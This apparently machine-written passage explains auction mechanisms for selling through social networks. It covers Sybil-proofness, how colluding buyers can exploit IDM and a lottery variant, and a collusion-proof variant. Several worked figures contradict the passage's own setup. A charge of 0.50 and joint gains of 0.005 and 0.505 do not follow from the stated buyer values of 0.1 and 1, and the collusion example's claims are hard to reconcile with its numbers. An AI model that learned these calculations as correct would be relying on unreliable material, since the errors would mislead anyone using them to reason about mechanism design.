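This version is Sybil-proof and keeps the earlier guarantee of v²/2 for the winner's expected value, where *v* is the highest value. If the seller knows *k* > 1 buyers, at most one of them can be critical for the highest bidder, so the seller earns at least (k − 1)/k of v²/2 on average. For k = 10 and v = 0.8, this bound is about 0.29. Zhang and colleagues have a Sybil-proof version for several objects, but it loses the guarantee on total value.

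Collusion is still a problem. Suppose the seller knows only two buyers, who each value the object at 0.1. They know each other and a third buyer, who values it at 1. Under IDM, the third buyer wins and pays 0.1. If the first two agree that one of them will stay out of the auction, the other gets the object for free.

The lottery is also vulnerable to collusion, because it charges the first buyer in the line half the square of the highest bid that would remain without that buyer. Suppose two buyers can each tell a third about the sale. If both take part honestly, the charge is 0.50 and their joint expected gain is 0.005. If one stays away, the third buyer can hear of the sale only through the other, so the charge disappears and their joint expected gain rises to 0.505.

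In the *collusion-proof* variant, the charge depends only on bids from people connected to the first buyer only through the seller. No group can then increase its total gain by misreporting or staying away, if its members know one another, directly or through other members, and agree on what the object is worth to them. In the example, all three buyers are connected, so the charge is zero whatever the first two do, and the seller earns nothing, compared with 0.50 from honest buyers under the ordinary version. The seller also earns nothing in any social network where all the buyers are linked to one another without the seller.
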